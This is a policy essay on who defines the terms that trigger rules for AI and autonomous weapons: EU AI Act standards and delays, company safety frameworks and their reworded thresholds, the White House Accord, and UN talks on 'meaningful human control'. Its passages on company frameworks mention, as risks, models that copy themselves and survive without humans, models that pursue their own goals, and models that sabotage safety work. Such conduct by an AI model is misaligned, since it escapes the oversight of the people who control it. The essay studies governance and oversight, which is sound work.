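The Commission answered that it holds no official statistics on who takes part. It pointed to a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the charge of domination. "Independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies, and the campaigners wanted such ties disclosed. A headcount also gives equal weight to a company engineer who drafts full time and an academic who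 joins one call a month.

Groups outside industry do have real roles in writing the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds some of this, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but those sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

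Money and numbers matter more here than for an ordinary product standard. The European Commission (2025) conceded, in an earlier letter to the same campaigners, that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law might appear as a new challenge for standards. Engineers can test how much weight a lift cable holds, but it is partly a political question how far rejection rates for men and women may differ before software counts as biased. The Commission's checklist pushes the committee towards answering that question, because it calls for reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices.

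Outsiders cannot easily see how the experts reach their answers. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. A code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else attended and whom they work for, and working documents stay inside the organisations. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade unions produce to bring more people into the work, must follow those confidentiality rules.

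The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right of access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission defends the secrecy by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. This is probably a sound reading of the case, but it gives people a right to read the rules only once it is too late to influence them.

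A public comment stage partly makes up for this, but CEN and CENELEC weakened it in October 2025 to save time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft wins enough support at that stage, they will skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. A consumer group could find a serious flaw, be told it was right, and still see companies rely on the flawed text until the next edition came out. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

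The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission (2026) reply. Two days later her office announced that she had still asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Who sets the start date

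The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. With the standards unfinished, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the duties begin after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. They would apply six months after that confirmation for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for Annex I products. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would begin on two backstop dates.

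| Commission confirms readiness on | Listed uses (Annex III) | Products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Final law (no confirmation needed) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Business groups disagreed about linking the duties to standards, according to a March 2026 European Union briefing. SME United supported the link. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to wait until a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred fixed dates. Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered its amendments "technical in nature", although it estimated that the new timetable alone would save businesses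 between €68 million and €204 million.

The postponement was more than a technical change for job applicants. Say the supermarket chain's software rejects someone in spring 2027. Under the original date, the vendor would already have had to test its data for bias and design the system so that people could oversee it. Under the new date, it doesn't have to do either yet, even though the software is on the Annex III list in both cases. For that applicant, postponing these duties has the same effect as deleting hiring from the list.

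The Commission's proposal would also have created another trigger definition, because someone would have had to decide when standards counted as "available". By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had legal effect. Companies that wanted more time would have said that one standard and some guidance were not enough, and the Commission would have had the final word.

Parliament and the Council kept the backstop dates but dropped the Commission's discretion over when the duties start. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) points out that the Commission has no power to amend the deadlines. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date. As the table shows, the Commission could only have brought the duties forward from the legislators' dates, so people affected by these systems lost a chance of earlier protection, though a small one given how slowly the committee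 was working. In return, companies got a date to plan for, and nobody can now lobby the Commission over whether the standards are ready.

Fixed dates also remove a bad incentive. If legislators had accepted the telecoms request without a backstop, the duties would have depended on how quickly a committee finished its work, and companies with a reason to avoid those duties sit on that committee. There is no evidence that anyone stalled deliberately. The original deadline gave the committee less than two years, while European standards take six on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Still, the committee was late and its industry members gained sixteen months. If the remaining standards are also late, companies will ask for another postponement, and they will have a precedent. Raposo, who thinks the Act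 asks too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only bought itself time.

For some systems the delay is permanent. The Act covers a high-risk system put on the market before the start date only if its provider later makes significant changes to the design. The European Parliament and Council explain in the 2026 regulation that once a single unit is lawfully on sale, the provider can go on selling others of the same type and model. A vendor that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, while a rival that launches a nearly identical product after the start date in December would have to meet all of them. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Moving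 the start date by sixteen months extended the exemption to another sixteen months of new products and gave their makers a reason to keep later changes small, or at least to describe them that way.

### A narrower "safety component"

Legislators used the same amendments to change which AI systems fall under Article 6(1). The European Parliament had wanted to move every law in Section A of Annex I to Section B, which Council of the EU (2026) negotiating papers list as one of five topics for talks on 28 April. Business associations had asked for something similar, arguing that existing product laws should deal with AI. The final compromise moved only the machinery law. The Commission must now write AI requirements into that law, and they have to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, AI in factory machines could be high-risk with no AI-specific duties.

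For the products that stayed, legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component". The old definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but did not explain what a safety function is. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new clause also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

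Another clause then limits that exclusion. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever its maker calls it.

Three pieces of lift software show how these clauses fit together. A program that decides which lift answers which call is there for efficiency and can at worst keep people waiting, so it falls outside the definition. A program that stops doors from closing on passengers is a safety component by purpose. A program that predicts when the brakes need servicing is harder to classify. Its maker sells it to cut maintenance costs, so its stated purpose isn't safety. If it misses a worn brake, someone could get hurt, which should bring it within the definition. But the maker could reply that the lift has a separate emergency brake and that engineers still inspect it every year, so a wrong prediction alone endangers nobody. The maker could have said the same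 before the amendment, but a regulator could also have argued that monitoring brakes is a safety function however the maker markets it, and that argument is now much harder to make.

The limiting clause also mentions health and safety but omits property, which the main definition includes. Software sold for convenience therefore appears to fall outside the definition if its failure would damage only property.

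The stated reason for the change was that the old wording was unclear and risked covering systems that the Act's risk-based approach did not justify covering. This is plausible, because someone reading the wording literally could have found a safety function in a lot of harmless software. But the regulation cites no new evidence about how often such components hurt people, and providers gained a say in how their own systems are classified. The loophole would have been much larger if the failure test had been removed.

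### A standards office for "frontier model"

As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for the most capable general-purpose models. It relied on a code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity. In the United States, Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposes to go further and have a technical body write the trigger definition itself.

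Maldonado argues that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis and that models with identical capabilities can face different rules. Congress should therefore direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the dangers these laws address, in consultation with the private sector, and to update it regularly. This goes well beyond the Great American AI Act draft, under which the center's director would only recommend changes. A capability-based definition could also cover the distiller, which falls below every American compute threshold in force. Express authority from Congress would make the definition easier to defend in court.

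Unlike a European standards body, the center is a government office inside the Commerce Department. This makes it more accountable than JTC 21 in one respect, because Congress can summon its director and cut its budget. Its weakness is that it depends on the administration. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the present center, with a new name and a mission more favourable to industry, without needing a vote. A year later the same department used export controls against Anthropic. If the center were free to rewrite a definition, an official could use that freedom to reward or punish a developer.

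The center's independence from companies is also doubtful. It has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, and a capability definition would need far more testing. If access stays voluntary, the companies being classified would control much of the evidence for the definition. Maldonado names only the private sector as a party to consult, which would leave out the academics, unions and consumer groups that at least have seats in Europe.

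The center probably has enough expertise but not enough independence. Congress could fix some of this in the statute by requiring developers to give the center access and requiring the center to publish each draft with its reasons. Without those conditions, the proposal would let whoever runs the Commerce Department define "frontier model".

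## Letting AI developers set their own danger thresholds

Under Maldonado's proposal, AI companies would control much of the evidence behind a government definition, but in their own safety policies they also write the definition. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. In these policies, companies promise safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. Each company describes the dangerous ability, tests for it and decides whether its model has it.

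### The developers' case

Developers learn about their models before anyone else does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could judge how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic only because the company gave it a private risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

The science of measuring danger is also young. Anthropic admits in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It stopped naming tests in advance in 2024 because its best tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them. If a legislature had written the 2023 tests into a statute, it would have had to amend the law to replace them.

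Companies can also move quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026, while California's first official recommendations on its frontier definitions are not due until January 2027. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that developers now adjust their models almost weekly, which makes "the model" awkward to define in law. He still wants outsiders to judge the firms, through private bodies that the government licenses to certify developers. Developers who opt in would get protection from some lawsuits.

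Good private definitions may also spread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that when recruits tell rival firms they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which is stronger evidence of influence.

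The obvious objection to letting developers set their own thresholds is that they have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust firms "checking their own homework", given the results in other industries. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. The case for letting developers decide therefore applies only until others are competent to do so.

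### How a company framework works

Three frameworks show the usual design. They include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). The table covers help with biological and chemical weapons, the danger that all three companies treat most similarly.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
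|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe | "High": gives such people meaningful help in creating known threats | "Critical capability level": helps actors with low or medium resources, adding to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Test | No fixed list; staff weigh all the evidence | Frequent automated tests, then deeper studies | "Early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
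| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety councils |
| What follows | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security against theft | Safeguards before release | Security measures, and a written safety case before release |

Small differences in how a developer words its threshold can change which models count as dangerous. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A new model that helps a novice no more than rival chatbots do still counts as dangerous under that wording, because the 2021 tools were much weaker. If the company compared each model with whatever was available on the day of release, each release would raise the baseline for the next, and no single model might ever add enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic guards against this in its threshold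 for novel weapons by suggesting the best models of 2023 as the comparison.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, and approves models under it. California divides comparable powers over SB 53 among the legislature, the Attorney General and the courts. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Except for the trustees and perhaps some directors, everyone involved in these checks works for the company or owns part of it.

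### Thresholds reworded

Anthropic is the easiest company to criticise because it keeps a public log of its revisions. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy described. It judged the risk from all four minimal. In three cases it changed the policy's text to fit what it had done or could do; for instance, it extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic's reason was that rushing made the tests worse, which is believable, but a regulated company that missed a deadline could not normally respond by doubling the time allowed.

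Under the same revision, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help went from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first described, needed the stronger protections. The revision also tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

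In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it did not have to protect models against any "sophisticated insiders." Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users getting around its safeguards. The timing made the change look worse, because eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of weakening the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic could be right about who is able to steal a model, but it cited no new information about insiders to explain the change.

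The most important rewording concerned AI research. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set one threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new research threshold requires either a model that could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

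The timing could suggest strategic redefinition, since Anthropic dropped the old threshold while it was struggling to show that the threshold had not been reached. In the company's defence, the new policy also has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage safety work from inside a company, which addresses much the same danger. Anthropic had already published sabotage reports on its strongest models, and it explained the difficulty in public before making the change. But it replaced a trigger that outsiders could picture, a model doing a junior employee's job, with one that requires a forecast to apply.

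Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. In March 2025 the threshold described abilities that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of a moderately resourced state. By July 2026 a model had to be able to replace a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. A model that halved a government's development time without replacing its leading chemist would seem to meet the old threshold but not the new one. The new wording is broader in one respect, because it covers any well-funded team and not only states. Anthropic said the change, made in May 2026, would better track the threat that concerned it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both this threshold and the research one as updated since the previous report, so readers comparing the two reports have to allow for different definitions.

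### Risk categories dropped and added

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons, autonomous behaviour and persuasion. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, so no level of skill at manipulating people would trigger its safeguards. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, including a ban on political campaigning, and by monitoring for influence operations. It limited the framework to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who once led the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive.

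Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. The two companies had much the same research available, so their disagreement was probably about what belongs in a safety framework. OpenAI can fairly say that propaganda does its damage gradually and that a company can correct its model after release, whereas a correction after an epidemic would come too late. But moving a danger into the usage rules removes it from the process in which a finding can delay a launch.

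### Clauses that depend on competitors

All three companies have written in exceptions that apply if rivals are less careful. In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them, since protecting one company's models does little if others leave theirs unprotected. In April OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only after confirming that the risk had really changed, and that it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

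Anthropic went furthest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let it deploy a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". It explained that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

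In its appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises delay in two cases. It will hold back development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no rival soon will. It will do the same if it has "strong evidence" that every rival with such a model has contained the danger and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic has promised no delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careful and others are not. It also decides how strong the evidence is, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

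GovAI's analysts thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not follow. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried in an interview with *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment setting off alarms. These judgments are compatible, because even if the old promise was unrealistic, outsiders could at least tell when a company had broken it.

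Clauses like these can also trigger one another. Suppose two developers each reserve the right to relax their safeguards if the other does. One keeps some safeguards confidential, and the other wrongly concludes that they are missing and loosens its own. The first now has a real reason to loosen too, although neither wanted to go first. OpenAI's condition that it must announce any adjustment is worth copying because it would make such a mistake easier to catch.

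### A threshold crossed on a forecast

Anthropic's research threshold came under pressure within months. The company defines "dramatic acceleration" as observed or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution to the research. In its example, ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, so double the rate would fit two years' progress into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). A rate 1.97 times the normal one would multiply it by about 76.

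In July 2026 the company narrowed the definition so that the threshold would not be met if progress were constant or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools made up the whole loss, the tools would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, which a steady pace would not show. That purpose is coherent, but a company can become heavily dependent on AI systems for research, and face the risks of that dependence, without any acceleration.

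The August risk report assessed the situation as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up in progress at less than a factor of 2, but wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The July rewording probably made no difference here, because progress was clearly speeding up.

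Outsiders could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Based on the public version, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thought the threshold had already been crossed (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

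Four days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. It made the announcement on 10 November in an amended prospectus for its share offering, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate notice on the company's policy page or in its newsroom. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models. The day before the announcement, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the definition includes expected progress. Including it makes sense for a safety measure, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, but it also means that the public must take the company's forecast on trust.

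The episode is evidence against the most cynical view of company thresholds, because Anthropic could have waited for more data or reworded the definition again and did neither. But crossing the threshold was less burdensome than it would once have been. The company's plan at this point consists of ambitious security research, logging and analysis of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. Outside review is compulsory only if two definitions are met: the model must be "highly capable", meaning it has crossed the research threshold, and the public report must be "significantly redacted" in the judgment of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust. The trust can also request a review at any time.

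On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its plan for the research threshold does not call for such a pause, although one of the competitor clauses could have required a delay if the company had a clear lead. Because Anthropic was not obliged to pause, it can resume releases when it chooses.

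### When the law enforces a private definition

California has made these company frameworks legally enforceable. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and a large frontier developer violates it by departing from its published framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law does not say where to set them. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could reword a threshold, release a model, and explain the change almost a month later.

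California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one involving roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an AI-assisted weapons attack. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats, and according to a footnote, the company deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. This is a legitimate way to comply, but journalists and researchers may not be reading the document that has legal force, and Anthropic may be able to loosen its better-known policy without changing the binding document. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation used figures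 close to California's. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The first prominent dispute over a published framework was about how to read one of its conditions. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards against a misbehaving model that its framework called for at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods.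 It believed that this model lacked that autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitute measures. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with the law.

The allegation does not show that OpenAI acted in bad faith, and OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense, since a model that cannot pursue a long plan has less chance to do harm on its own. But the company added the extra condition when it released the model, then relied on tests it admitted were indirect to conclude that the condition was unmet. It could have amended the framework first and published a justification. If such a case reached a judge, it would be useful to apply the contract law rule that ambiguities in a document count against whoever drafted it. But courts tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favour the company. SB 53 does not specify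 which approach applies to a framework that a company wrote for itself.

The EU also lets companies set their own thresholds, but it specifies risks they must assess. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signatories to its safety chapter set their own "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and defined at least partly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. Companies must explain why the risk is acceptable and give their framework to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories must also assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, which signed, can therefore leave persuasion out of its own framework but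 must still assess manipulation for the EU. Because companies choose how high each tier sits, the regulator could see that a tier was weak, but the tier would not necessarily break a rule. To challenge it, the Commission would have to argue that the company's justification was inadequate.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It runs to one page (Silva, 2026, *Superintelligence Accord*) and has four layers of controls and audits, with legislation left open for later (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). The vice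 president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The accord is one page long, which leaves little room to define which models need controls, what counts as an adequate control, or what an auditor has to examine. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord carries no penalty. A company that interpreted its promise in its own favor would face embarrassment and, if it had misled customers, perhaps a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

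The gaps began to close in December. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start a month before there are common standards to audit against. Until then, the natural standard is each company's own framework. Whoever drafts the common standards will write the accord's most important definition without a legislative vote. If the companies supply the draft, the accord will make their private thresholds the official minimum.

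### Who could declare "AGI"

OpenAI gave up sole control over deciding when it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), though that decision concerned money more than safety. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its early deal with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived, so the board could end valuable Microsoft rights by declaring a vague term met. In late 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI, and they extended some of Microsoft's rights past that point. An April 2026 amendment made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run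 until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, which removed most of the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft had the bargaining power to insist on an outside judge and later to make the term matter less, but the people a safety threshold protects have no say when a company rewrites it.

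## Whether to define "meaningful human control" of weapons

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the states that a definition would bind can veto it. A clear majority of states wants a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The United States and Russia accept that people should stay in charge of such weapons, but want to decide for themselves what that involves. In 2026 the US Defense Department had a similar argument with one of its software suppliers.

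### From a campaign phrase to a UN draft

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper criticising the UK's policy on autonomous weapons. The group argued that the law of armed conflict assumes a person behind each attack, and that states should specify what that person must do.

Three years later, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out for the group what the phrase requires. The person must have accurate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, enough time to judge, and the power to step in. Someone must also answer for the result. The weapon has to be predictable and reliable, because people cannot control a machine whose behaviour they cannot foresee. On this account, a person who presses "fire" on a computer's prompt, without understanding why, has no real control.

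Some older automatic weapons come close to this standard. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes systems that shoot down incoming shells and missiles. The user is beside the weapon and can switch it off, and the target is simple enough that the user can tell what might trigger the weapon. Newer weapons move, cooperate in swarms and recognise more complicated targets, so the user is less likely to know what they will hit.

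Governments have discussed human control of weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017 and adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 the states agreed that people must retain "human responsibility" for decisions to use force. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, notes that the talks had run into difficulty over how to define the weapons.

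By December 2025 the draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025)), which combined the campaigners' word "control" with the Pentagon's "appropriate" and "judgement". Campaigners noticed the change, and the UN's list of side events for September 2026 includes one whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA).

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

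The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise that judgment. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the 2012 version of that definition became the most common one in the debate.

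The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government said at the Geneva talks in 2018 that the word is flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. The department therefore decides what is appropriate, mostly through the officials who design, test and command the weapon.

The directive adds a senior review for autonomous weapons. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

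Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with crews against sudden attacks, if they fire at objects and not people;
- supervised systems that protect deployed drones in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

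These exemptions are themselves trigger definitions. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment, but no senior official has to check that they do.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*). Small Wars Journal (2026) lists respect for the chain of command among the aims of the update. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the department how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemies manipulating autonomous weapons into killing American troops or civilians. The update was due by 3 September, but the administration had not published a new version by late September.

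### The case for each approach

Supporters of a definition argue that a ban can't be enforced unless everyone can tell what it bans. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and regulates all others so that people keep that control. If each government sets its own meaning, a state accused of breaking the treaty can reply that its weapon meets the standard it set. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine international law, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Russia told the same meeting that states should choose the "forms and methods" of control themselves.

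Their second argument is about accountability. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, contends that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon that is not under meaningful human control. If the software picks an ambulance as a target and the soldier could not have known, the soldier may have a good defence, and the programmer can blame the soldier.

The best argument for leaving the phrase undefined is that weapons differ so much. A ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and requiring a person to approve each shot could sink the ship. For a drone searching a town, approving each shot may be the least that anyone should accept. A single definition would therefore either ban the gun or do little to restrict the drone.

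Governments that write a definition into a treaty are also bound by it for a long time. A rule written in 2013 could have required a live radio link to an operator, which would favour the side with better jammers and might tempt the other side to ignore the rule. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could do less harm to civilians, in which case a strict rule might lead to more deaths.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different things. The American argument is a reason not to require the same level of control for every weapon. It is a much weaker objection to a minimum standard, such as a rule that whoever is responsible for an attack must know what kinds of object the weapon will strike, and where. The ship's crew can meet that standard without approving each shot.

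The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that rules can be specific without prescribing decision times or controls. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank is very unlikely to stop being a military target, whereas a civilian bus is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it and may be full of civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

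### What Geneva agreed in September

The experts' final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the international law scholar Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded a military weather station that merely sends data to a missile battery. The final wording requires only that they operate together. Because the definition also depends on capability, Sari argues, it could cover a sensor that is able to send data to a weapon, whether or not anyone intended that use.

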